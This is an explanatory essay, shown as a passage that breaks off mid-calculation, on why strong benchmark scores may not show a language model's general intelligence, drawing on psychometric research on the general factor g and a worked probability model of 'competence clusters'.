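# Why benchmark performance on a sample of tasks can mislead about a language model's general intelligence

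## The inference from test scores to general intelligence

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers and outside researchers judge these models mostly by tests. When a model does well on several quite different tests, many people conclude that it is generally intelligent, meaning that it can handle most intellectual work, including work the tests don't cover. The test scores alone are not enough to support that conclusion. The same inference about people has further support, because those who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Researchers disagree about whether anything comparable holds for language models.

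In *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026), the AI and cognitive science researcher Melanie Mitchell describes how developers build language models. During training, the model receives a stretch of text with the last word missing and assigns each word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate program then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections, to make the correct word more probable. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early model, had about 175 billion parameters. Later, developers also train the model on conversation, code and mathematics, and on human raters' choices between competing answers. This procedure neither guarantees nor rules out that skill at one task brings skill at another.

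A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. The well-known GSM8K, for example, has more than eight thousand school maths word problems, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice to DARPA, the American defence research agency, which funded much early AI research whose sweeping promises went largely unmet. In the late 1980s DARPA had researchers compete on concrete problems instead, with public data for building their systems and unseen data for testing them. Freiesleben and Zezulka find it ironic that researchers are again claiming general capability, now citing benchmark scores as evidence.

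Companies encourage this inference. Mitchell observes that announcements of new models almost always feature benchmark results, usually ones where the new model beats its competitors. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, its announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported a score of 74.2 percent, with tools, on Humanity's Last Exam. According to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, nearly a thousand specialists contributed to the benchmark's 2,500 questions, and the best model in early 2025 scored 8 percent. A reader who sees such a score in a table beside good results in programming and law will easily assume the whole table measures a single ability.

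The models are very strong. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis open since 1991, as OpenAI reported in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (LessWrong, December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results. The dispute is over what such successes let us conclude about tasks that nobody has tested.

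### The argument in steps

A task family is a group of tasks that require much the same skill, such as school algebra or reading a clock face. The target domain is all the tasks that a claim about ability is meant to cover. For a claim about general intelligence, this is roughly all the intellectual tasks that people can do. The letters A to E stand for five tested task families, for example competition mathematics, programming, legal questions, reading comprehension and physics.

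1. The model scores well on tasks A to E.
2. Either A to E are a fair sample of the target domain, or skill at A to E goes with skill at the rest of it.
3. So the model is capable across the target domain.

Premise 1 can fail, for instance when the test questions were in the training data. But most of the difficulty is in premise 2, which gives two separate reasons for drawing the conclusion.

The first warrant is representative sampling, the principle behind opinion polls. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, supply notation that makes it exact. Let *Q* be a probability distribution over the tasks in the domain, fixing how much each task counts, and let *f<sub>M</sub>(t)* be the score of model *M* on task *t*, between 0 and 1. The model's generality is then its expected score over the whole domain:

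*E<sub>G</sub>(M) = E<sub>t∼Q</sub>[f<sub>M</sub>(t)]*

A benchmark score is an average over a fixed subset of tasks. If the testers drew enough tasks at random from *Q*, this average will be close to *E<sub>G</sub>(M)*. Freiesleben and Zezulka list the usual conditions for this kind of inference: the test data must be independent of the model, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them.

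Even a careful attempt to recreate a sample can produce different results. Freiesleben and Zezulka report that when researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark for classifying photographs, by its original recipe, the models did about 11 to 14 percent worse on the new pictures, although their ranking held. Sampling is harder still for general intelligence, because nobody has a list of all intellectual tasks to sample from. Freiesleben (2026) notes in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* that test makers often choose data because it is available, not because it is representative. Biased selection can also lower models' scores. Humanity's Last Exam excluded every question that the leading models of the day could answer, and mathematics makes up 41 percent of the remaining questions. A score on it, whether 8 percent or 74 percent, therefore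 doesn't estimate a model's average ability across intellectual work.

The second warrant, correlated skills, can hold even when the sample is not fair. The five tested families could all come from one part of the domain, and the inference would still hold if skill in that part reliably accompanied skill elsewhere. A bar examination works this way. It covers a small and rather bookish part of what lawyers do, yet the University of Sydney article points out that a good result lets us predict a competent lawyer, because for people the understanding needed to pass carries over to the job. The article denies that a language model's pass similarly predicts skill at counselling a nervous client.

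*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains that short tests suffice for people because people misunderstand concepts in few and orderly ways. Someone who believes that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions expose the error. Mancoridis and colleagues call a minimal set of such questions a keystone. Of all the ways people interpret the concept, only the correct one gives right answers to the whole set. The method carries over to models if they misread the concept only in ways that people do. A model that misreads it in some other way may answer every keystone question correctly and still have the concept wrong.

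To test whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues gave seven models 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. Yet after defining a concept correctly, they failed 40 percent of the tasks that required them to produce an example of it, and 40 percent of those that required them to edit one. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so these rates can't be assumed to hold for current models, but the condition applies to any model. The study also shows that one of the two warrants can hold when the other fails. A model that gets 95 percent on a random sample of examination questions should get about 95 percent on a second sample, whatever the nature of its misunderstandings. Random sampling justifies that prediction, but only for more examination questions.

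The two arguments therefore fail for different reasons. The sampling argument fails because of how people chose the tasks, and a better choice would fix it. The correlation argument depends on how a model's abilities correlate, which test designers don't control. Dhar and colleagues argue that evaluators can drop the assumption of an underlying trait called intelligence and measure breadth of performance instead. This removes one common explanation of why skills should correlate, so the inference depends entirely on sampling. Their proposal still requires a diverse and representative sample of tasks, which is hard to obtain.

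Adding more benchmarks strengthens the inference to general intelligence less than one would expect. In *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, Reynolds (2026) borrows a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far fits the hypothesis that emeralds are green, but fits equally well the hypothesis that they are "grue", meaning green if first examined before some future date and blue otherwise. Similarly, a model's success in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fits the hypothesis that it has a general capability, but it also fits narrower explanations. The model may succeed because the questions come in familiar formats, overlap with its training or need only a few steps. Testing a fifth subject in the same format would not rule out any of these hypotheses. Reynolds argues that to decide between them, testers have to vary the suspected condition or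 sample the target tasks directly.

Psychologists discuss such problems in terms of construct validity, which is how well a test measures the ability it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a study of language-model benchmarks, divides construct validity into parts, two of which correspond to the two warrants. Content validity is whether the tasks represent all the important aspects of the ability, and convergent validity is whether results correlate with those of tests for similar abilities. A benchmark's name can hide a failure of either. Mitchell pointed out in *AI now beats humans at basic tasks*, published in the newsletter aiguide in 2024, that beating people on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" is different from beating them at reading comprehension.

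Readers infer general intelligence from test scores out of habit. Freiesleben remarks that when we call a person a sharp reasoner, we also expect broad knowledge and a good memory, and we carry these expectations over to a model described in the same words. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this habit in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people how a model had answered one question and asked how likely it was to get another right, collecting 18,972 judgements across 79 kinds of task. For most random pairs of questions, seeing the first answer did not change people's beliefs about the second, but when beliefs did change, they changed in predictable ways. When mistakes had serious consequences, the larger models of the time could do worse than smaller ones on the questions people trusted them with, because a short exchange had left people overconfident.

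### Three meanings of "general"

People disagree about general intelligence partly because "general" can mean that a system has many abilities, that its abilities rise and fall together, or that it can learn new tasks.

A table of scores bears most directly on the first meaning. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes a similar definition from Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. According to the paper, the drawback of defining intelligence by performance is that one must keep adding benchmarks without ever completing the list.

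The second meaning comes from the study of human differences. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts how the psychologist Charles Spearman observed in 1904 that scores on diverse mental tests correlate positively. This kind of correlation exists only across a population of test-takers, so one model's scores cannot show it, however high they are.

The third meaning goes back to the AI researcher François Chollet's distinction between having skills and acquiring them efficiently. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) sums it up as asking "can it learn to do X" instead of "can it do X". This leaves open what counts as learning, for instance whether a model learns a task when a user explains it in the prompt. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theory of AI evaluation, likewise separates high performance across diverse tasks from the ability to accumulate and recombine skills.

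Breadth of skill and the ability to learn new tasks don't always occur together. Training a system separately on a thousand tasks might give it a wide range of skills that are unconnected to each other, and no ability to do a new task. A system that learns quickly, on the other hand, may begin with hardly any skills.

### The argument in use

People drew this inference well before the current models. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes the "Sparks" paper, which credited GPT-4 with a form of general intelligence after tests on mathematical puzzles, deduction, expert knowledge and games. Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* compared the language models of its day to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now regarded as the first general-purpose electronic computer, arguing that they too were already general, though crude beside their successors.

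The most discussed recent version of this inference appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, in a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks entitled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*. In Erika Johnson's account for the University of California, they reject requirements that no human meets, such as perfection or mastery of every task, and deny that an intelligent system must be built like a brain. They look instead for breadth, meaning abilities across domains such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within those domains. They sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest consists of ordinary conversation and literacy, the expert tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields, and the top tier requires revolutionary scientific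 breakthroughs. Chen and his co-authors judged that leading models had reached the first two, which looks cautious given the mathematical results of the following autumn.

Their strongest point is that fairness requires judging machines as we judge people. We call other people intelligent because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. In a passage quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, they concede that no single test is conclusive but argue that evidence accumulates, for machines as for people. They add that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than models now provide.

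If general intelligence means breadth and depth across the domains they list, this argument hardly needs premise 2, because a model that has shown those abilities is generally intelligent by definition. The comparison with people does need premise 2. A short conversation is enough evidence for a person because we know a great deal about how human abilities go together. If that knowledge does not apply to a model, it is not prejudiced to ask for more evidence. The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a similar point in the comments on Daily Nous. A glance is normally enough to tell that a piece of fruit grew on a plant, he argues, but not once we learn that many people have been making imitation fruit. Another commenter there, Daniel Story, points out that Chen and his co-authors change the target domain. They start from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, then dismiss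 tasks involving the body as a human-centred demand.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, replied in Nature with Quattrociocchi and Capraro and published a longer version online. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they accept that a generally intelligent system would presumably do well on benchmarks, but deny that a system that does well on benchmarks must be generally intelligent. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills under controlled conditions, and developers increasingly train models on material that resembles the benchmarks. Similar behaviour can also come from very different processes. In a classic experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, including photographs they hadn't seen before, but no one credits the pigeons with flexible reasoning beyond that. In a more relevant study they cite, models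 often matched people's final ratings of news sources but stayed confident where the evidence was thin and people held back, so agreement on the ratings was a poor guide to how a model would handle doubtful evidence.

Two of the reply's points are weaker than the rest. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite modest economic returns from AI, but those depend on how firms adopt it as well as on what it can do. They also play down AI mathematics as correct proofs of isolated open problems, found mainly by recombining known techniques, but the results of late 2026 no longer fit that description. Their logical point still holds, because even a spectacular run of proofs is mainly evidence of ability in mathematics. The disagreement is also partly about what "general intelligence" means. Chen and his co-authors use it to mean demonstrated breadth, whereas Quattrociocchi and colleagues require reliable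 performance on unfamiliar tasks, and a model could have much of one and less of the other. The philosophy blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) criticizes details of the Nature argument, but its main objection is to the question itself.

In an essay in The Yale Review, Mitchell writes, "For humans, one kind of skill can often predict abilities at similar skills," and adds that this is not so for AI. One example is a school problem about counting kiwis, to which researchers at Apple added the irrelevant remark that five of the fruit were smaller than average. Several models did far worse on problems altered in this way than on the originals, whereas a child who can do the sum would seldom be confused by the size of the fruit. The models in that study are well behind today's, so it illustrates the pattern but does not measure its present extent. Mitchell's claim is also too broad, since a model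 that solves one set of algebra problems will normally solve another set much like it. The inference is doubtful when it extends to tasks that seem similar to us because people who can do one can usually do the other.

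## How general ability is inferred from correlated skills in people

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have measured how closely the scores are related for more than a century. They use the correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and 1, where 0 means that one score is no guide to the other and 1 means that a person's standing on one test fixes their standing on the other. Hundreds of studies have found positive correlations, even between tests as different as vocabulary and mental rotation (picturing how a shape would look if turned). Psychologists call this pattern the positive manifold, and Kovacs and Conway (2016), in *Process Overlap Theory*, consider it perhaps the best replicated finding in their field. It lets us predict how a person will do on an untested task, but only roughly and under certain conditions.

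### What Spearman found

For his 1904 study, Spearman first tested the twenty-four oldest children at a Berkshire village school, one by one, on how finely they could distinguish tones, weights and shades. He collected several rough measures of intelligence without defining it in advance. These included a teacher's ranking of the children by brightness and the oldest girl's ranking of them by common sense. At a preparatory school, he compared boys' pitch discrimination and musical talent with their class rank in classics, French, English and mathematics, after adjusting for age.

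The correlations at the preparatory school were all positive, ranging from 0.40 between pitch discrimination and musical talent to 0.83 between classics and French. Musical talent correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination. When Spearman ordered the six abilities from classics to music, the correlations shrank almost steadily along each row of the table. He concluded that all six draw on one common ability, classics heavily and music much less. He held that this ability fully explains the correlation between any two activities that are at all dissimilar, but that closely related ones, such as Latin translation and Latin grammar, have something further in common.

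Some of Spearman's conclusions went well beyond his data. His chief correlation at the preparatory school came from just 22 boys. He also corrected for measurement error by dividing each correlation by a figure for how consistent the measurements were. In the village school, this raised the average correlation between intelligence and sensory discrimination from 0.38 to almost exactly 1, and he concluded that the various kinds of intelligence and the various senses all have the same thing in common. Later research supports the positive manifold but not this conclusion. Kovacs and Conway report that elementary tasks correlate with IQ at less than 0.30.

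### From a table of correlations to a general factor

Psychologists summarise such correlations with a single statistical dimension, the general factor, or *g*. A test's loading is its correlation with this factor. In the simplest model, a person's score on test *i* is

*x<sub>i</sub> = λ<sub>i</sub>g + e<sub>i</sub>*

where *λ<sub>i</sub>* is the loading and *e<sub>i</sub>* is everything peculiar to that test, including luck. Both *x<sub>i</sub>* and *g* are in standard deviations from the average. The standard deviation is the usual unit of spread, and about two people in a hundred are more than two of these units above average. If the peculiar parts of different tests are unrelated, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Four tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5 therefore correlate like this:

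| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 (loading 0.8) | – | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Test 2 (loading 0.7) | 0.56 | – | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Test 3 (loading 0.6) | 0.48 | 0.42 | – | 0.30 |
| Test 4 (loading 0.5) | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | – |

Researchers calculate the loadings from the correlations. For test 1, they can multiply its correlations with tests 2 and 3 and divide by the correlation between those two. This gives 0.56 × 0.48 ÷ 0.42 = 0.64, the square of the test's loading, 0.8. They can also use the table to check whether a single factor fits. If it does, each of the three ways to split four tests into two pairs should give the same product when the two pairs' correlations are multiplied. Here 0.56 × 0.30, 0.48 × 0.35 and 0.40 × 0.42 all equal 0.168. With real scores, chance makes the products differ a little, so researchers use statistical programs to find the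 loadings that best fit the whole table. Kovacs and Conway stress that any table with only positive correlations will yield a general factor on which every test has a positive loading. This is a theorem of algebra, so finding *g* in such a table adds no evidence beyond the correlations themselves.

The square of a test's loading is the share of the variance in its scores, roughly the differences between people's scores, that is associated with *g*. The four shares in the example average 43.5 percent, which is similar to real figures. Kovacs and Conway cite one estimate of about 40 percent and another of 50 percent, for diverse sets of tests in large samples. Narrower abilities account for part of the remainder. Vocabulary and reading comprehension, for instance, correlate more closely with each other than with mental rotation. In 1938 the psychologist Louis Thurstone tried to replace the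 general factor with several separate abilities, but these turned out to correlate too. Psychologists now usually place *g* at the top of a hierarchy, with narrower abilities beneath it.

Now suppose a person scores 2 standard deviations above average on each of the first three tests. The best estimate of their *g* weights each score by the test's loading, divided by the variance that *g* leaves unexplained:

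*ĝ = Σ[λ<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub> / (1 − λ<sub>i</sub>²)] ÷ (1 + Σ[λ<sub>i</sub>² / (1 − λ<sub>i</sub>²)]) = 9.06 ÷ 4.30 ≈ 2.11*

The estimate slightly exceeds 2 because doing so well on three tests is rarer than doing so on one. Multiplying it by the fourth loading, 0.5, gives an expected score of about 1.05 on the fourth test. Actual scores will vary around that figure with a standard deviation of about 0.9, only slightly less than the 1.0 of the whole population. If scores follow a bell curve, about one in eight such people will score below average on the fourth test, and only about one in seven will score at least 2 standard deviations above average.

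So the inference works only modestly, even in people, and giving more tests would do little to improve it. Even if we knew the person's *g* exactly, the spread would still be 0.87, because *g* accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the fourth test. The untested task's loading on *g* limits the prediction. If it were 0.2 instead of 0.5, the expected score would be about 0.42, and if it were zero, three excellent results would not help predict the score.

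### The indifference of the indicator

If the aim is only to measure *g*, it hardly matters what the tests are about. Spearman (1927) called this the indifference of the indicator in *The Abilities of Man*. He argued that any two tests that correlate equally highly with *g* measure it equally well, even if one is a silly stunt and the other a feat of logic. He gave eleven tests to 114 children aged about twelve and thirteen. The tests included naming opposites, judging how likely statements were and recalling a story. After correction for error, every test correlated with *g* at 0.74 or more.

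This is why a psychologist can use a few odd puzzles to estimate a person's general ability. But the condition is hard to meet, because psychologists can only learn a test's correlation with *g* by giving it to many people along with other tests. This correlation can also change between studies. The opposites test correlated 0.89 with *g* among Spearman's 114 children but only 0.37 in another investigation he cites. Judging slightly different speeds of a metronome correlated only 0.32 with *g*, so a person with a high *g* may well be mediocre at a task like that.

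### Rival explanations of the correlations

Psychologists agree much more about the correlations than about their cause. The simplest explanation is that every mental task uses a single capacity, which people have in different amounts. Spearman thought of it as mental energy. Later candidates include the speed of mental operations, the efficiency of nerve transmission and working memory, which holds information in mind while one uses it. None is generally accepted. According to Kovacs and Conway, the condition of the brain's white matter, a promising candidate, explains only about 10 percent of the variation in *g*. They also point out that brain damage can impair spatial ability and leave verbal ability intact, or the reverse, which is hard to explain if both depend on one capacity. Defenders of a single capacity can answer that the damage affects only the narrower abilities below *g*. Kovacs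 and Conway accept this kind of reply for differences between the sexes, but find it less convincing for brain damage.

Correlations can also arise when tests use overlapping sets of small processes, none of them common to all the tests. Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, demonstrated this with dice. Each imaginary test was a set of dice, and its score was their total. Some dice counted towards more than one test. One test used 20 dice and another 21, with five in common, so their scores correlated at 5 ÷ √(20 × 21) = 0.244. Thomson designed ten tests so that no die counted in more than five of them. He and his students threw 5,220 dice to imitate a class of 36 boys, and the results passed the checks that Spearman treated as proof of a general factor.

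Thomson had chosen the overlaps deliberately, and he warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. He argued that Spearman's mathematics could not settle whether it exists. In a later version of the theory, each task uses a random sample from a large stock of elementary processes, which he called bonds. Critics have replied that some very narrow tests have high loadings, although a narrow test should use few bonds. Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, objects that a bond that can help with any task is already a piece of general ability, so the theory assumes what it should explain.

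A third explanation looks to childhood. van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues, in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, proposed in 2006 that abilities start out unrelated and become correlated because they help one another grow. A better short-term memory, for example, makes it easier to develop good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. The theory, known as mutualism, borrows its equation from the study of animal populations:

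*dx<sub>i</sub>/dt = a<sub>i</sub>x<sub>i</sub>(1 − x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>) + a<sub>i</sub>Σ<sub>j≠i</sub>M<sub>ij</sub>x<sub>j</sub>x<sub>i</sub>/K<sub>i</sub>*

Here *x<sub>i</sub>* is the level of ability *i*, *a<sub>i</sub>* its speed of growth, *K<sub>i</sub>* the limit it would reach on its own, and *M<sub>ij</sub>* the strength of the help it gets from ability *j*. Growth stops when each ability equals its own limit plus the help from all the others. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and drew every limit independently, so that nobody had a general capacity. Without mutual help, the final abilities hardly correlated. When every *M<sub>ij</sub>* was 0.05, the correlations were near 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. Two simulated people could have the same high average, one because of high limits for memory and the other because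 of high limits for language.

Van der Maas and colleagues compare correlated abilities to the features of lakes. If the lakes with the cleanest water also had the most plant and fish species, biologists could explain the pattern by how the parts of a lake support one another, without looking for a single underlying quality. The simulation shows that mutual support among abilities is enough to produce a general factor, but it is not evidence that children's abilities really develop this way.

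Kovacs and Conway's own proposal, process overlap theory, resembles Thomson's but gives a special role to executive processes, which people use to keep a goal in mind and direct attention. Many kinds of task need these as well as specialised verbal or spatial processes, and a failure in either leads to a wrong answer. Suppose someone manages the executive part of a question half the time and the specialised part nine times in ten. Their chance of a right answer is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45, whether the question is verbal or spatial, and perfect specialised skill would raise it only to 0.5. Weak executive processes therefore lower scores on all kinds of test. In this theory, *g* is a summary of several abilities, much as general health is a summary of the state of various organs, and it causes nothing itself. *What Is IQ?*, a later paper by Kovacs and Conway, interprets IQ in the same way.

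The prediction of a fourth score from three others is the same whichever explanation is right, because the calculation uses only the correlations. In Tredoux's algebra for Thomson's theory, for example, if test 1 uses a random 64 percent of a person's bonds and test 2 a random 49 percent, about 31 percent will be common to both, and the correlation is 0.3136 ÷ √(0.64 × 0.49) = 0.56, the same as in the table above. Bartholomew and colleagues, in *Measuring mental capacity* (2013), call Thomson's model and Spearman's statistically indistinguishable, although the two describe the brain very differently. Van der Maas and colleagues also ran their simulation with no mutual help and with limits that correlated at 0.5, as they would if one capacity lay behind them all. The scores looked much the same as under mutualism.

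The explanations lead to different predictions about change. Under mutualism, for instance, a child who gets better at one skill should later improve at others, whereas a single fixed capacity gives no reason to expect that. Whether the correlations will hold for an unusual person therefore depends a good deal on what causes them.

### Conditions for the inference

A correlation between test scores depends on the people tested. Kovacs and Conway illustrate this with a puzzle in which one must find the missing shape in a coloured pattern. Solving it reliably requires telling the colours apart, but colour vision explains none of the differences in score among people with normal sight, because they all see the colours well enough. In a group with impaired colour vision, it might explain much of the difference. An ability that everyone in a population has will not show up in the correlations,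 even when the tasks depend on it. A language model may lack abilities that nearly all people share, so human correlations aren't enough to establish what its scores predict. Any general factor found among models needs separate evidence.

The samples also leave some people out. Spearman excluded one boy at the preparatory school as mentally too abnormal to include with the others. This is reasonable for studying the usual pattern, but the resulting correlations are a poor basis for predictions about a boy like him. Kovacs and Conway cite developmental disorders that impair spatial abilities but spare certain verbal skills, or do the opposite. If someone used the usual correlation to infer such a person's spatial ability from their verbal scores, the estimate would be badly wrong.

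The inference also assumes that nobody has prepared the person for the particular test. Simply having taken a test before raises the score. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (2025) reports average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations when people retake the identical test, and 0.22 to 0.23 when they take a different version. *Response Time Reduction Due to Retesting in Mental Speed Tests* distinguishes three possible causes: a real increase in ability, less disturbance from irrelevant influences, and skills useful only for that test. The third makes the score misleading, and *Upon Repeated Reflection* cites research in which practice and coaching raised aptitude scores without improving the ability. If coaching of this kind had added 0.4 to each of the three scores in the worked example, the person's uncoached level would be 1.6, and we should expect about 0.84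 on the fourth test instead of 1.05.

Preparation can also weaken the correlation, even when everybody gets the same amount. Spearman found higher correlations after some preliminary practice, while the French psychologist Alfred Binet found that correlations with intelligence almost disappeared when people repeated a test. Spearman allowed that his own result might reverse at high levels of training. *Within-person structures of daily cognitive performance differ from between-person structures* (Schmiedek, Lövdén and colleagues, 2020) describes a study in which 101 young adults practised memory and speed tasks on about a hundred days. Before the practice, performance on the working-memory tasks correlated with reasoning, measured by a separate paper test, at between 0.82 and 0.96, depending on how fast the items appeared. Afterwards the correlations were between 0.50 and 0.68. In one of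 the three speed conditions, the fall was small enough to be chance. In another, the correlation fell from 0.87 to 0.50. At that lower correlation, someone 2 standard deviations above average in working memory would be expected to be 1.0 standard deviation above average in reasoning, compared with 1.7 before the practice. The participants had no coach, but the result makes it likely that coaching on a narrow set of tasks would have a similar effect.

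Correlations between skills also depend on people's wider history of learning. Spearman noted that the correlations between subjects were lower at Columbia University than at his preparatory school and did not follow the same neat order. He put this down to specialisation, since university students choose the subjects that suit their plans and neglect the rest, whereas schoolboys study everything on roughly equal terms. When people specialise, a high mark in one subject partly reflects time taken from other subjects.

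Savants are the extreme case, with one outstanding skill, such as naming the weekday of any date or playing long pieces of music by ear, and marked disabilities in other areas. Spearman knew that musical talent could occur without much general ability, and noted that the best musician at the preparatory school was far from the top intellectually. He replied that a correlation is only a tendency, and that it can be used to estimate how often exceptions will occur. With his correlation of 0.63 between music and classics, about one in twenty boys who were 2 standard deviations above average in music would be below average in classics.

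That answer works for a schoolboy with a gift for the piano but not for a savant. Suppose that skill with calendar dates correlated with reasoning at 0.4. Then only about one in four thousand people who are 3 standard deviations above average with dates should be at least 2 standard deviations below average in reasoning. Such profiles are not unusual among savants. The correlation describes people who acquired their skills in the ordinary way, so an examiner who saw only a savant's best skill would wrongly expect good reasoning.

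### Differences between people and abilities within one person

The general factor, *g*, describes differences between people, and it need not be an ability that each person uses on every test. Kovacs and Conway separate two statements about an imaginary test-taker, John. The first is that if John does better than most people on a vocabulary test, he will probably do better than most on mental rotation too. The second is that John used his general intelligence to answer both tests. The positive manifold supports only the first, because the same pattern of scores could arise under Thomson's theory or mutualism, where no single ability is at work in both tests. Kovacs and Conway add that the last survivor of a collision between the Earth and a meteor would still have mental abilities but would have no *g*, because there would be no other people to compare the survivor with.

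Schmiedek and colleagues tested whether the pattern of correlations between people also appears within each person. They took nine of the tasks that participants practised, covering working memory, memory for events and lists, and speed of comparison. For each participant, they checked whether good days on one task were also good days on the others. The answer differed from person to person, and the general factor was much weaker than it is between people. They used an index that reaches its maximum of 3 when all nine tasks share equally in one common dimension. The index was 2.93 for differences between people and 2.08 for changes within people, and the latter fell to 1.06 once they removed long-term trends such as improvement through practice. With those trends removed, the correlations between people predicted someone's good and bad days no better than guessing that person's average for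 almost all the tasks.

These results do not rule out a general capacity, because one that stayed constant from day to day would produce differences between people but no daily changes in any one person's scores. The study also tested only healthy young adults on a limited set of tasks, and the daily sessions probably depended more on mood and motivation than a single test does. But it does show that correlations found between people cannot be assumed to hold within one person.

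Schmiedek and colleagues cite earlier findings that training people on one task does not reliably improve their performance on another, even though people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. If months of drill improve a pupil's arithmetic, we cannot infer that the rest of their work has improved as well, because the correlation between arithmetic and other subjects comes from comparing different pupils.

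## What a sample drawn from a competence cluster can and cannot show

A language model can be strong at many kinds of task and weak at others, so a tester who happens to examine only its strengths will see it succeed repeatedly. How much those successes should raise our confidence about untested tasks depends on how the tester chose the tests. We can calculate the increase under a few simplifying assumptions.

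### What counts as a competence cluster

A competence cluster is a group of task families in which a model is reliably strong, while it is not reliably strong in others. The phrase is not an established technical term. Applying it requires choosing a target domain, a division of that domain into task families, and a pass mark. The model's level in a family is its expected score on a new task from that family, which is the average of *f<sub>M</sub>(t)* over the family's tasks. The cluster contains every family in which this level reaches the pass mark, provided that several families do and others do not. Because the level is defined by new tasks, memorising the questions on one algebra test does not put algebra in a model's cluster.

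How tasks are divided into families affects the result. If a model is strong in 12 of 20 families and someone merges the eight weak ones into two broad ones, it is now strong in 12 of 14. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, argue that any way to list and weigh all the goals and environments in which a system might succeed is arbitrary, so two equally plausible schemes can give very different totals. This is a good reason to distrust any single figure for how general a model is. It matters less for whether success on some tasks predicts success on others, because people who disagree about that can usually agree on a rough list of tasks.

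A competence cluster can cover thousands of different tasks, so a model with one differs from narrow AI, which usually means a system that does one task or a small fixed set of tasks, such as the chess computer Deep Blue. The model is closer to what the philosopher Susan Schneider calls a savant system, which surpasses people in at least one skill and falls short of them in others. But Schneider's term compares the system with people, whereas a competence cluster depends only on the pass mark. Even a model that beat people at everything could have one if the pass mark were high enough.

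In The Irish Times' *How ‘jagged intelligence’ can reframe the AI debate* (2026), François Chollet denies that current AI has general intelligence and adds, "What it has is a lot of different skills." A competence cluster would not settle whether he is right, because its skills could be separate or share a common basis.

Human specialists also have strong and weak fields, but we can usually tell from their training where the gaps are. A tax lawyer may know no organic chemistry, but still reads, counts and plans about as well as other adults. With a model, we can't assume that the gaps are predictable or that it has ordinary abilities outside its strong areas. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models did poorly on tasks in invented languages, although they had done well on established tests of reasoning and language understanding. The paper rejects the explanation that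 the new tasks require some other ability, because it regards abstraction that is sensitive to meaning as part of much of what people call reasoning. It considers it more plausible that some of the established benchmarks don't measure what they are supposed to measure. On either explanation, someone who looked only at the established benchmarks would have missed the weakness.

A competence cluster also differs from random error. Two models can both average 90 percent, one by scoring 90 percent in each of ten families and the other by scoring 100 percent in nine and zero in the tenth. On a fresh set of questions, the first model's mistakes could turn up in any family, while the second model's would all be in the same family again. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models passed and failed them, and found that failures were quite predictable. Given one task that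 a model had failed and one that it had passed, the method rated the failed task as riskier about 88 percent of the time. But some tasks are hard for every model, and that alone would make failures predictable, so this figure doesn't prove that each model has a cluster of its own.

### Five tests and twenty task families

Suppose the target domain has 20 task families and a model passes five tests, each from a different family. The model may be strong in all 20 families or in only 12. For simplicity, assume it passes every test in families where it is strong and fails every test in families where it is weak.

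The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the five passes favour breadth. It is the probability of five passes for a model strong in all 20 families divided by the probability for a model strong in 12. If the ratio is 1, five passes are equally likely under both hypotheses and are not evidence for either.

The broad model is certain to pass all five tests. If the testers drew the five families at random from the 20, the clustered model passes only if every draw happens to land in its 12 strong families:

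*12/20 × 11/19 × 10/18 × 9/17 × 8/16 ≈ 0.051*

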